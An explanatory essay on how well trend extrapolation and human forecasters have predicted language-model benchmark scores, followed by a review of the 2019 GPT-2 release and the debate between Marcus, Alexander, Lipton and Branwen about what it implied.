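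Multiple-choice tests need an adjustment for guessing. With four options, random answers score 25%, so a raw score of 44% is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden applied this method to the eight models of different sizes in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. He sorted their test results into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and fitted both straight lines and S-curves. Most categories improved at similar rates as the loss fell. He thought the straight lines would probably predict scores above 90% too early, and that the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

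Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times more compute, which would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more would be enough. He was forecasting scores at a given amount of compute, so turning his estimates into dates also requires a forecast of how much developers will spend.

### Checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

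Finnveden first checked his extrapolations against Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he added PaLM's scores without refitting the S-curves, which were based only on the GPT-3 models. On average, PaLM's scores were on the trend. PaLM did better than expected on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and worse on answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to.

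The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Google had not published PaLM's loss in a comparable form, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and training data. He also weighted all the categories equally, which he called arbitrary. And he thought PaLM was arguably below the trend, because two years of better training techniques should have put it above a trend based on compute alone.

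In 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. For PaLM-2 he had to rely on a leaked report of its size, so its effective compute could have been anywhere from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. Its average score was slightly above the trend at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end. The range was so wide that the check was very unlikely to fail.

OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original analysis. GPT-4 beat the trend on school science questions, matched it on everyday common sense, and fell short on pronoun resolution and on reading comprehension with arithmetic. The average was again on the trend. But by then Finnveden had replaced the 2020 scaling law with DeepMind's Chinchilla law and refitted the curves to include PaLM, so the result supports the general method more than his 2020 forecasts.

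OpenAI could make such predictions with far better information than outsiders, who have to guess its training methods and budget. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company reliably predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

*GPT-4 Predictions* (2023), a blog post published a month before GPT-4's release, shows how much those guesses matter. It estimates GPT-4's training compute from the likely number of chips and months of training, then uses the Chinchilla law to predict a loss of 1.87. From a straight line through five earlier models, it predicts a score of 78.9% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

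The forecast was 7.5 points too low. It implied about 21 wrong answers in every hundred, and GPT-4 gave fewer than 14. Most of the error seems to have come from the compute estimate. Epoch later estimated GPT-4's compute at about four times the predicted amount. Using that figure in the same formula, with the same model size, gives a loss of 1.83 and an MMLU score of about 88%, less than two points too high. The fitted line was therefore accurate, but nobody outside OpenAI had the right compute figure to use with it.

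### What back-tests measure

Researchers can back-test an extrapolation method on existing models. They fit a curve without the largest or latest models, then compare its predictions with those models' actual scores.

David Owen (2023), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated benchmark scores using 36 model sizes from 11 families. He fitted an S-curve to pooled scores from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the curve's predictions were off by an average of six percentage points. The error grew as he extrapolated further.

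Individual tasks were much harder to predict. Owen forecast more than half of them with an error below 10%, but he was far off on some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Pooling tasks helps because one task's sudden improvement partly offsets another's slow progress. The method also requires models that have already made some progress on the test, since scores near zero are little help in predicting when they will start to rise.

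Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Three methods started from training compute and three from the release date. Two of the six predicted a benchmark score directly. The other four first predicted general ability, measured by either PC-1 or Chatbot Arena rating. PC-1 is a single number that captures most of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks, and Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote on which of two models' answers they prefer.

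They sorted the models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and used it to predict the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the best models of each period, in percentage points. This is a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight.

| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
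|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method with the smallest error uses only a model's release date and assumes that general ability will keep rising at the same rate. This is convenient for outsiders, because companies have largely stopped publishing their training compute. But the ranking is based on few models, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the method's lead may be partly due to luck.

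Back-tests also make extrapolation in general look more accurate than it is. The researcher already knows the outcome when choosing the curve and the benchmarks, and can discard a method that fails. Only forecasts made before the outcome is known avoid this problem.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned such forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MMLU, and another was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The other two tested image and video recognition.

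The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. The MMLU result was also well above their forecast, and both results fell outside their 90% ranges. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were within four points of the results. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted, and he had expected less progress than the forecasters did.

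Extrapolating the trend available in 2021 would have been no more accurate. Ajeya Cotra's 2023 review for the blog Planned Obsolescence quotes MATH's creators, who found that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and that continuing trends would not bring much progress. The best model scored about 7%, so anyone who extended that trend by a year would probably have forecast a score below 10%. The human forecasters were therefore slightly closer, but both forecasts were badly wrong.

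Google's Minerva model caused the jump. Google took PaLM, trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. None of these changes was visible in a plot of accuracy against model size. Google published the result on the day of the contest's deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

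For MMLU in 2022, even a rough trend requires some hindsight. A line through the scores of GPT-3 and the smaller GPT-J, using losses from the Chinchilla law, gives 53% at the loss of the model that set the 2022 record. This estimate favors trend extrapolation, because the law did not exist when the contest began and GPT-J scored barely above guessing. The forecasters were still four points closer to the record score.

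A year later, there were more results to extrapolate from. For MMLU, a straight line from GPT-3's 44% in May 2020 to the 2022 record, dated to the contest's deadline, gives 79% by June 2023. Dating the record to March 2022, when Chinchilla was published, raises that to 84%. For MATH, the same method gives 81%, starting from 7% in January 2021.

| Best score by 30 June | Hypermind forecast | Simple trend | Result |
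|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 12.7% | Probably below 10% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, 2022 | 57.1% | 53%, with hindsight | 67.5% |
| MATH, 2023 | Result within its range | 81% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, 2023 | 72.5% in July 2022 | 79–84% | 86.4% |

The trend clearly beat Hypermind on MMLU in 2023 but missed by 11 points on MATH, where the line was drawn through one huge jump, as if jumps of that size would continue. Steinhardt, who entered his own forecasts that summer, did well on both. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly better than his.

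Steinhardt explained his MATH forecast by listing possible improvements and estimating how much each would add. He included better prompting, more mathematical training data and larger models, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. This approach could allow for changes in method that a fitted line leaves out. But two successful forecasts are limited evidence for it, especially since he had just seen everyone underestimate progress when he made them.

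Low effort and a website that limited how much uncertainty people could express may explain some of Hypermind's errors. Prizes averaged about $20 per participant for each yearly question. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and imposed no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

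### The persuasion tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger and colleagues had specialists and superforecasters argue for four months. They also asked them to forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2024. In the opening round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was 55%, so they gave a higher score no more than a 5% chance. A model reached 69.6% by June 2023, before the forecast period had begun.

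Many of the forecasters probably hadn't heard about Minerva, because they made their first forecasts around July 2022. Before Minerva, the trend on MATH was nearly flat, so extending it would have produced the same mistake. The AI specialists gave higher forecasts from the start, perhaps because more of them had seen the new result rather than because they had better judgement.

Both groups revised their answers by October. The specialists' final median for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. In August 2023, Metaculus users' median was 88.9%. They gave a 25% chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the specialists'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. If those estimates were sound, both groups had been far too confident that progress would be slower, the superforecasters more so. This compares the groups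 with a later, better-informed forecast, so it doesn't replace scoring them against the 2024 results.

For MMLU, the straight line that gives 79% to 84% for June 2023 reaches about 90% or more a year later. That is close to what Metaculus users expected after seeing GPT-4, although the line uses only information available in mid-2022. The superforecasters could have improved their MMLU forecasts by extending the recent trend. For MATH, the line passes 100% during 2024, so it gives no usable forecast.

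### One year ahead, for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey asking people to forecast scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers from its 421 respondents, who were a different group from the conference authors in the large expert surveys. Most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

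Pimpale and colleagues published trend forecasts for January 2026 on three of the same benchmarks. They extended the trend in Chatbot Arena ratings over time and used an S-curve to convert the ratings to benchmark scores. Their figures for the first two benchmarks below assume that developers worked to get the best performance from each model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Survey median | Trend | Result |
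|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | None | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | None | 40.7% |

The forecasters and the trend extrapolation were off by almost the same amount on the two benchmarks where both forecasts were percentages. On RE-Bench, the forecasters were much closer. The trend may have been too low because it relied on test runs in which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had made little effort to get the best out of the models. The RE-Bench result also covers only five of the seven tasks, so the near-perfect survey median looks more precise than it is.

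Expert forecasts can't be usefully compared with trend extrapolation on OSWorld or FrontierMath. The survey gave only one starting score for OSWorld, 24.5%, which isn't enough to fit a trend. The FrontierMath record rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model, and a line through those two scores would have passed 100% within months, so it isn't a sensible extrapolation to compare with the forecasters' impressive estimate of 40%.

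Some respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI found that many of those who underestimated Cybench scores had not extended the existing trend and had simply reasoned that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents noted that scores usually climb quickly in the middle of the S-curve, and their forecasts were too high, which suggests that experts who use trends can make the same errors as trend extrapolation.

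Respondents did worse on questions about the world outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Extrapolating a trend would have been only slightly more accurate. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the true starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

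Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. Their median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three ratings rose. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

### The length of tasks, for 2026

METR measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete. It records how long each task takes skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes about 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Unlike a percentage score, this measure has no ceiling in principle.

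The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about this measure between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the best horizon had therefore made almost all the progress that the panel expected over eight months.

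A trend's forecast would have depended on the year the trend starts from. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Those figures are for tasks that models complete half the time, so applying them to the 80% horizon assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. If the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April, it would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year on the slower trend and nearly 11 hours on the faster one.

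The panel's year-end medians were therefore close to the slower trend. If a later model in 2026 goes well beyond four hours, the recent trend will have been more accurate. But the year's final value may be hard to establish. METR warned in May that its current tasks cannot reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours, and Mythos had already reached that limit.

The panel's longer-range forecasts do diverge from both trends. Experts gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. The slower trend reaches eight hours in August 2027 and the faster one in November 2026. Going from the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would require the doubling time to lengthen from months to about three years. A slowdown is possible, but the experts' medians imply a very sharp one just after the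 end of 2026.

### Where extrapolation breaks

New ways of training or using a model can change the relationship between compute and scores, as Minerva did for mathematics in 2022. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their own forecasts might be too low for a similar reason. They had fitted their curves mostly to models that improved through larger training runs, but OpenAI's o1 had just shown that a model could also improve by using more compute to reason before it answered.

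Some abilities also appear abruptly. In the GPT-3 data, scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling letters barely moved across the smaller models, then rose steeply. Finnveden did not extend straight lines through these scores. A sudden rise can come from scoring only the final answer, even when the underlying skill improves gradually. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves 11% of the problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

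Tests become less informative as scores approach the ceiling. Finnveden noted in 2022 that several of his benchmarks were almost solved, so new models could reveal little about the trend. Faulty questions can also put the real ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 5–10% on SWE-bench Verified, and so doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall there. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark, so they may be why the forecasters and the trend both overshot.

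An extrapolation can have the right curve but the wrong inputs, as *GPT-4 Predictions* did. Forecasting the inputs takes judgement. Both groups in the persuasion tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost around $100–180 million. In 2023, Cotra expected one to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Extrapolating from compute would give very different results depending on which figure was used.

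### How much this bears on writing

The benchmark record supports using recent trends as a starting point, especially for pooled scores a year or so ahead, but it doesn't show that extrapolation is generally more accurate than human forecasts. Human forecasts were more accurate on MATH in 2023 and on RE-Bench, extrapolation was more accurate on MMLU in 2023, and neither predicted Minerva's results. The record also doesn't contain many independent cases, because the same few advances moved several of the scores at once.

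A computer can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run a program, but it has no such check for an essay. In mathematics and programming, developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. This difference matters for both expert forecasts and trend extrapolation, because methods that raised scores on MATH from 7% to 50% in a day may do little for a story, and fast progress on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that novels will soon improve as quickly.

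General ability still connects benchmark scores and writing ability to some extent. Most categories in the GPT-3 data improved together, and PC-1 works as a predictor because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Some parts of writing, such as following instructions and getting facts right, probably improve too. Style and originality may not, and none of the benchmarks scored here measures them.

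Chatbot Arena comes closer to measuring writing, because its ratings come from people choosing the answer they prefer. Pimpale and colleagues found that the best models' ratings rose almost linearly over time. But the votes cover all kinds of requests, including programming, and no human writers compete. The trend can therefore show that models are improving relative to each other, but not how they compare with a good human writer.

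One of these extrapolations, *GPT-4 Predictions*, addressed writing directly. It took the detection test from the GPT-3 paper, fitted a line relating each model's loss to readers' accuracy, and extended it to GPT-4. The line fell below 50%, which the post took to mean that people might not be able to tell GPT-4's text from human writing. This was plausible for ordinary readers of short news articles, but their accuracy with GPT-3 was already 52%, only two points above chance, which left little to predict. The forecast could not cover practised readers, who still recognised articles by newer models in 2025, because the GPT-3 test had not included any.

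## Reading an early result: GPT-2 in 2019

In early 2019, GPT-2 could write a few fluent paragraphs before the text became contradictory or drifted off topic. Commentators drew very different conclusions about the future of machine writing, and several of their claims are specific enough to check against later models.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on 14 February. The model had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT, and more than ten times as much training data. The data consisted of 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep the quality up, OpenAI used only pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three.

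OpenAI then tried GPT-2 on existing benchmarks without training it for any of them, which researchers call zero-shot testing.

| Test | GPT-2 | Previous record | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.7% | 63.7% | At least 92% |
| LAMBADA (a word that depends on a long passage) | 63.2% | 59.2% | At least 95% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |
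| Children's Book Test, names | 89.1% | 82.3% | 92% |

GPT-2 closed about three-quarters of the gap between the previous record and human performance on the children's book nouns, but only about a ninth of the gap on LAMBADA. A reader of the announcement could conclude that machines were close to human level or far from it, depending on the test. GPT-2 could also translate, summarise and answer questions a little, though far less well than specialised systems.

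Most of the public attention went to a story about unicorns. OpenAI's prompt described a scientist discovering a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued it as a news report, with a named biologist, quotations and a theory of where the animals came from. OpenAI disclosed that this version took ten tries. The number of tries matters a great deal for judging the model, because a model that writes a good passage only one time in ten still has a 65% chance of producing at least one good passage in ten tries.

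OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen its GPT-2 samples by hand, but thought they were not far from typical. It estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. The model did worse on technical subjects. Its typical faults were repetition, sudden changes of topic and physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

The unicorn story had faults too. The essayist Sarah Constantin went through it line by line in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). The animals are named "Ovid's Unicorn" for their distinctive horn, though Ovid has no connection to it, and in the next sentence they have four horns. The biologist then suggests that unicorns arose when humans met unicorns. Constantin argued that people who skim don't notice these errors. Whether even this showpiece sample looked human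 therefore depended on how carefully someone read it, and later detection studies found the same for much better models.

### The staged release and what it taught

OpenAI at first released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. It released the others over the following nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
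|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) |
| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI expected other groups to reproduce the model, but wanted to limit how many could do so at first and to give people time to study each version before the next came out. When deciding on the May release, it considered how easily each size of the model produced coherent text, how soon others would publish something similar, and what people were already doing with the smallest version. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* reports that by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and released the full model.

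The absence of known misuse is only weak evidence that the fears were exaggerated, because the largest version had not been public and successful fake news would be hard to trace to a model. OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), provides more direct evidence. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but thought it was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

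Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In one of their early groups, 72% of participants found a GPT-2 story credible, compared with 83% for a genuine New York Times article. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2022), which they wrote with Miles Brundage of OpenAI, reported that people mostly could not tell GPT-2's news stories from human ones. Political allegiance affected which stories people believed, but reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. A model can therefore write believable text without being very persuasive, so whether its text is dangerous has to be tested separately from whether it seems human.

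### An ordinary advance, oversold

Many researchers thought the announcement was out of proportion to the work. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, called the results "interesting but not surprising" in a February 2019 blog post that Zeus News reproduces. Language models trained on large collections of text already dominated the field. Google had recently used a similar network to compose piano music that stayed coherent for surprisingly long stretches, and in 2015 Lipton had trained networks to generate fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He accepted that such technology carried risks, but he was puzzled by the decision to withhold a model that used the same methods as everyone else's.

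Publicity made GPT-2 harder to judge independently. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quotes the researcher Matt Gardner complaining that journalists had received early access under an embargo while no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. For months, outsiders had to judge the best version of GPT-2 mainly from samples that OpenAI had chosen.

Lipton made one checkable claim, that any of tens of equally strong labs would produce such work within a month or two. He was roughly right, if a little optimistic. In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a news-writing model the same size as GPT-2. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released a reproduction of GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia described a model more than five times larger. These were a handful of groups rather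 than tens, and they took three to six months, but their work shows that OpenAI had no secret method.

The same reasoning failed a year later. GPT-3 also used a well-known design, but according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the largest comparable rival five months after its announcement was still Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model, a tenth of GPT-3's size. Other labs knew how to build a bigger model but had not decided to pay for one. Lipton's criticism was about how new the method was, which has little bearing on how much it could improve, and steady progress with methods the whole field already uses can still be fast.

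### A step towards general ability

Scott Alexander was much more excited by the same samples. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), he compared GPT-2 with the human brain, which constantly predicts what it will see and hear next. He thought the brain does more than predict, but he considered prediction so general a procedure that a system that got good at it might pick up many other abilities along the way.

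A researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was only a statistical pattern matcher that blended up text from the internet. Alexander replied that this might describe people too (SSC Podcast, 2019). His example treats blending and understanding as differing by degree. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, a more careful one changes a few words, and a still more careful one changes the sentence structure. Someone who keeps only the concept and expresses it in completely new words is no longer plagiarising, and we would normally say that this person understands the subject.

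The argument shows that "it only matches patterns" is not a sufficient objection, but it doesn't show how far along that scale GPT-2 was or whether more training would move it further. The best evidence for Alexander's view in 2019 was that GPT-2 had learned to translate and summarise a little without being trained for either task. GPT-3 strengthened that evidence considerably, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The forecast "a step towards general intelligence" has held up well on direction, but it had no date or test, so it deserves less credit than a riskier prediction would.

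### Fluency without understanding

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, made the most detailed case against GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He began by crediting GPT-2 with sentences that were almost always grammatical and, in small amounts, often indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also found that it usually kept to the topic and the characters, and that it handled typing errors impressively well.

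His objection was that GPT-2 didn't know what it was writing about. By then the full model was public, so he could write his own prompts:

- Asked for the total after someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, it answered five.
- With one cookie on each of four plates, it counted 24 cookies.
- Someone who grew up in Athens spoke fluent Greek, but someone from Hamburg spoke fluent English and someone from Mykonos spoke Creole.
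- Told that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives there, it concluded in one attempt that Peter had no love for her.

On a small benchmark of such questions that Marcus had presented the month before, GPT-2 was right about 20.6% of the time.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told The New Yorker (2019) that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that people constantly meet words they did not predict and still understand them. He argued that understanding a story means keeping track of who did what, where and why, which word prediction doesn't do. He concluded from GPT-2's failures that this huge experiment in learning without built-in knowledge had so far failed, and that it was time to invest in other approaches. A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a hybrid system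 that would combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

In 2022 Alexander returned to Marcus's examples in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, where he described a recurring cycle in which a critic finds tasks that supposedly need true intelligence, a larger pattern matcher does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. He reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that later versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In a reply quoted in that post, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better and more likely to get any given example right, but he still saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

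Rerunning those prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because Marcus had published them and later models may have trained on his essay. But memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, given results on other tests. By the end of 2025 the best model solved about 40% of the very hard problems in FrontierMath, so language models could clearly do simple sums such as adding one trophy to two.

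Marcus was right, though, that GPT-2's errors came in the same confident prose as its correct answers, and that making the prose more fluent did not make it reliable. Chatbots in 2026 still sometimes invent facts, and RAND's researchers checked and revised what the models drafted for their forecasting report. Later models usually overcame the specific failures that critics named, but critics who expected some unreliability to persist have been right so far. Their claim is much safer, because nobody can say when it has failed unless it specifies an acceptable error rate. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, from late 2022, includes one such claim, a warning that language models "may never be" good at reliably working out what a user wants.

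Both sides also chose their examples. OpenAI picked good samples by hand. Marcus notes that The Economist, which published an "interview" with GPT-2, discarded four less coherent or less funny answers for each one it printed. Marcus himself looked for failures. When Marcus and Davis (2020) repeated the case against GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they designed difficult questions, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered well. They disclosed all this, and their examples prove that GPT-3 could fail badly. But neither their examples nor the unicorn sample from GPT-2 can show how often each model failed or succeeded.

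### A curve that had not bent

Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after GPT-3 came out in 2020, so he could compare it with GPT-2. He gave less weight to any single passage than to prediction error, which was still falling along the expected curve. This surprised him because he had thought that several large models released after GPT-2 showed the curve starting to flatten, and that by about 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. He changed his mind after seeing the results from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

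He also explained why lower error should eventually bring understanding, a step Marcus rejected. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character. It can reach about 5 bits by learning how common each letter is, 3 or 4 by learning words, and below 3 by learning which words occur together. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. By then the easy improvements are gone, and much of the remaining error comes from rarer mistakes, such as describing someone as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead. To avoid these, the model has to keep track of what is happening in the text, which is the ability Marcus found missing.

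Branwen and Marcus could therefore agree that GPT-2 lacked this ability. They disagreed about whether training a larger model on more text would produce it. Branwen admitted that the theory alone had never convinced him, because the necessary text might not exist, or a model might keep collecting facts and surface patterns without learning to reason. The gains GPT-3 made in practice persuaded him.

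He expected developers to keep scaling, perhaps by 100 to 1,000 times, and the gains to continue. He was right about the direction. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, and it was far more capable. He also expected, more specifically, that a model with 10 trillion parameters would solve pronoun puzzles like those in the Winograd test. That forecast is harder to score because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a larger set of such puzzles, up from 81.6% for GPT-3.5 but still below the human score of about 94%.

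Branwen predicted the technical trend better than the critics he mocked, but he misjudged how other companies would react, and their decisions about how much to spend set the pace. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race and that Google and DeepMind lacked the conviction to compete, yet Google presented its 540-billion-parameter PaLM in 2022. He also asked in the essay whether companies would soon be discussing models a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and thousands of tasks. The answer in an editor's note of October 2025 is "Roughly, yes".

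### Level, rate and ceiling

The commentators were often answering different questions: how good GPT-2's writing was, how fast machine writing was improving, and whether there was a limit to what training on word prediction could achieve. Marcus's trophy and plate examples are good evidence on the first and Branwen's curve is good evidence on the second, but both men also used their evidence to answer the third.

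A single sample shows how well a model writes, but only if the reader knows how the sample was selected. To estimate how fast writing ability is improving, a forecaster needs at least two measurements made in the same way. The unicorn story and Marcus's cookie example came from the same model eleven months apart, but they don't meet this requirement. The first was the best of ten attempts and the second came from a search for failures, so anyone who compared them would conclude that GPT-2 had got worse.

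Comparable measurements did exist from the start, because OpenAI had tested all four sizes of GPT-2 on the same benchmarks. On LAMBADA, their perplexities from smallest to largest were 35.1, 15.6, 10.9 and 8.6. In nats, the losses are 3.56, 2.75, 2.39 and 2.16. Between the two largest versions, doubling the size cut the loss by about 9.5%. GPT-3 was about 113 times larger than the largest GPT-2, which is nearly seven doublings. If each doubling cuts the loss by 9.5%, GPT-3's loss should be

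2.16 × 0.905^6.8 ≈ 1.09 nats

which is a perplexity of 3.0. GPT-3 scored 3.0 when it saw no examples.

The close match is partly luck. Drawing the curve through the smallest and largest versions instead gives 2.4, and the same method for the Penn Treebank predicts a perplexity of about 18, whereas GPT-3 scored 20.5. The choice of curve also benefits from hindsight, although Baidu's researchers had published power laws for language models in 2017. Still, a forecaster in February 2019 could have estimated roughly how well a model a hundred times larger would predict text. That estimate would not have shown whether the model would write good essays or when a company would pay for it.

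Readers' ratings, by contrast, suggested diminishing gains from larger models. When the Cornell researchers compared GPT-2's sizes for OpenAI's follow-up report, the 355-million-parameter version had a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. Someone who extended this trend would have expected little improvement from a larger model, yet a year later lay readers could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. Credibility may have levelled off because even a genuine news story doesn't score 10. Extrapolation therefore requires at least two comparable measurements, on a measure where scores still have room to rise.

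By Alexander's figures, the 2022 expert panel, despite having seen two large improvements, gave a later date for AI writing a school essay than the 2016 panel had.

We still don't fully know whether next-word prediction has a ceiling, because developers changed the method before anyone found one. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) explains that next-word prediction is now only one stage of training. Marcus can fairly say that companies needed more than prediction. But the later stages are mostly further training of the same kind of network, not the hybrid design he proposed, and they start with models that learned most of their language by predicting text.

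*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an essay written after GPT-3, falls between the two camps. It describes GPT-3 as less clever than its admirers believed, but expresses equal bafflement at people who shrugged at a simple recipe for improving models with almost physical regularity. This view was reasonable on the evidence available. Rapid improvement matters even when models are still weak, but it doesn't guarantee that they will ever be good enough for a particular job.

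### An early success that stalled

Some flawed demonstrations, unlike GPT-2, do not lead to a polished product a few years later. Machine translation is one example. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, suggested that machine translation might be an accomplished fact in important fields within three to five years. Funding collapsed after a committee advising the American government found in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much.

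The 1954 program knew only 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers chose sentences it could handle. They had one result, on selected material, and no second measurement to compare it with, such as the program's accuracy on unseen text with a vocabulary ten times larger. Extending the program also required people to write more rules, which interfered with one another and could not cope with words with several meanings. GPT-2's four versions, by contrast, used the same design, and the larger ones did better on tests that other people had written.

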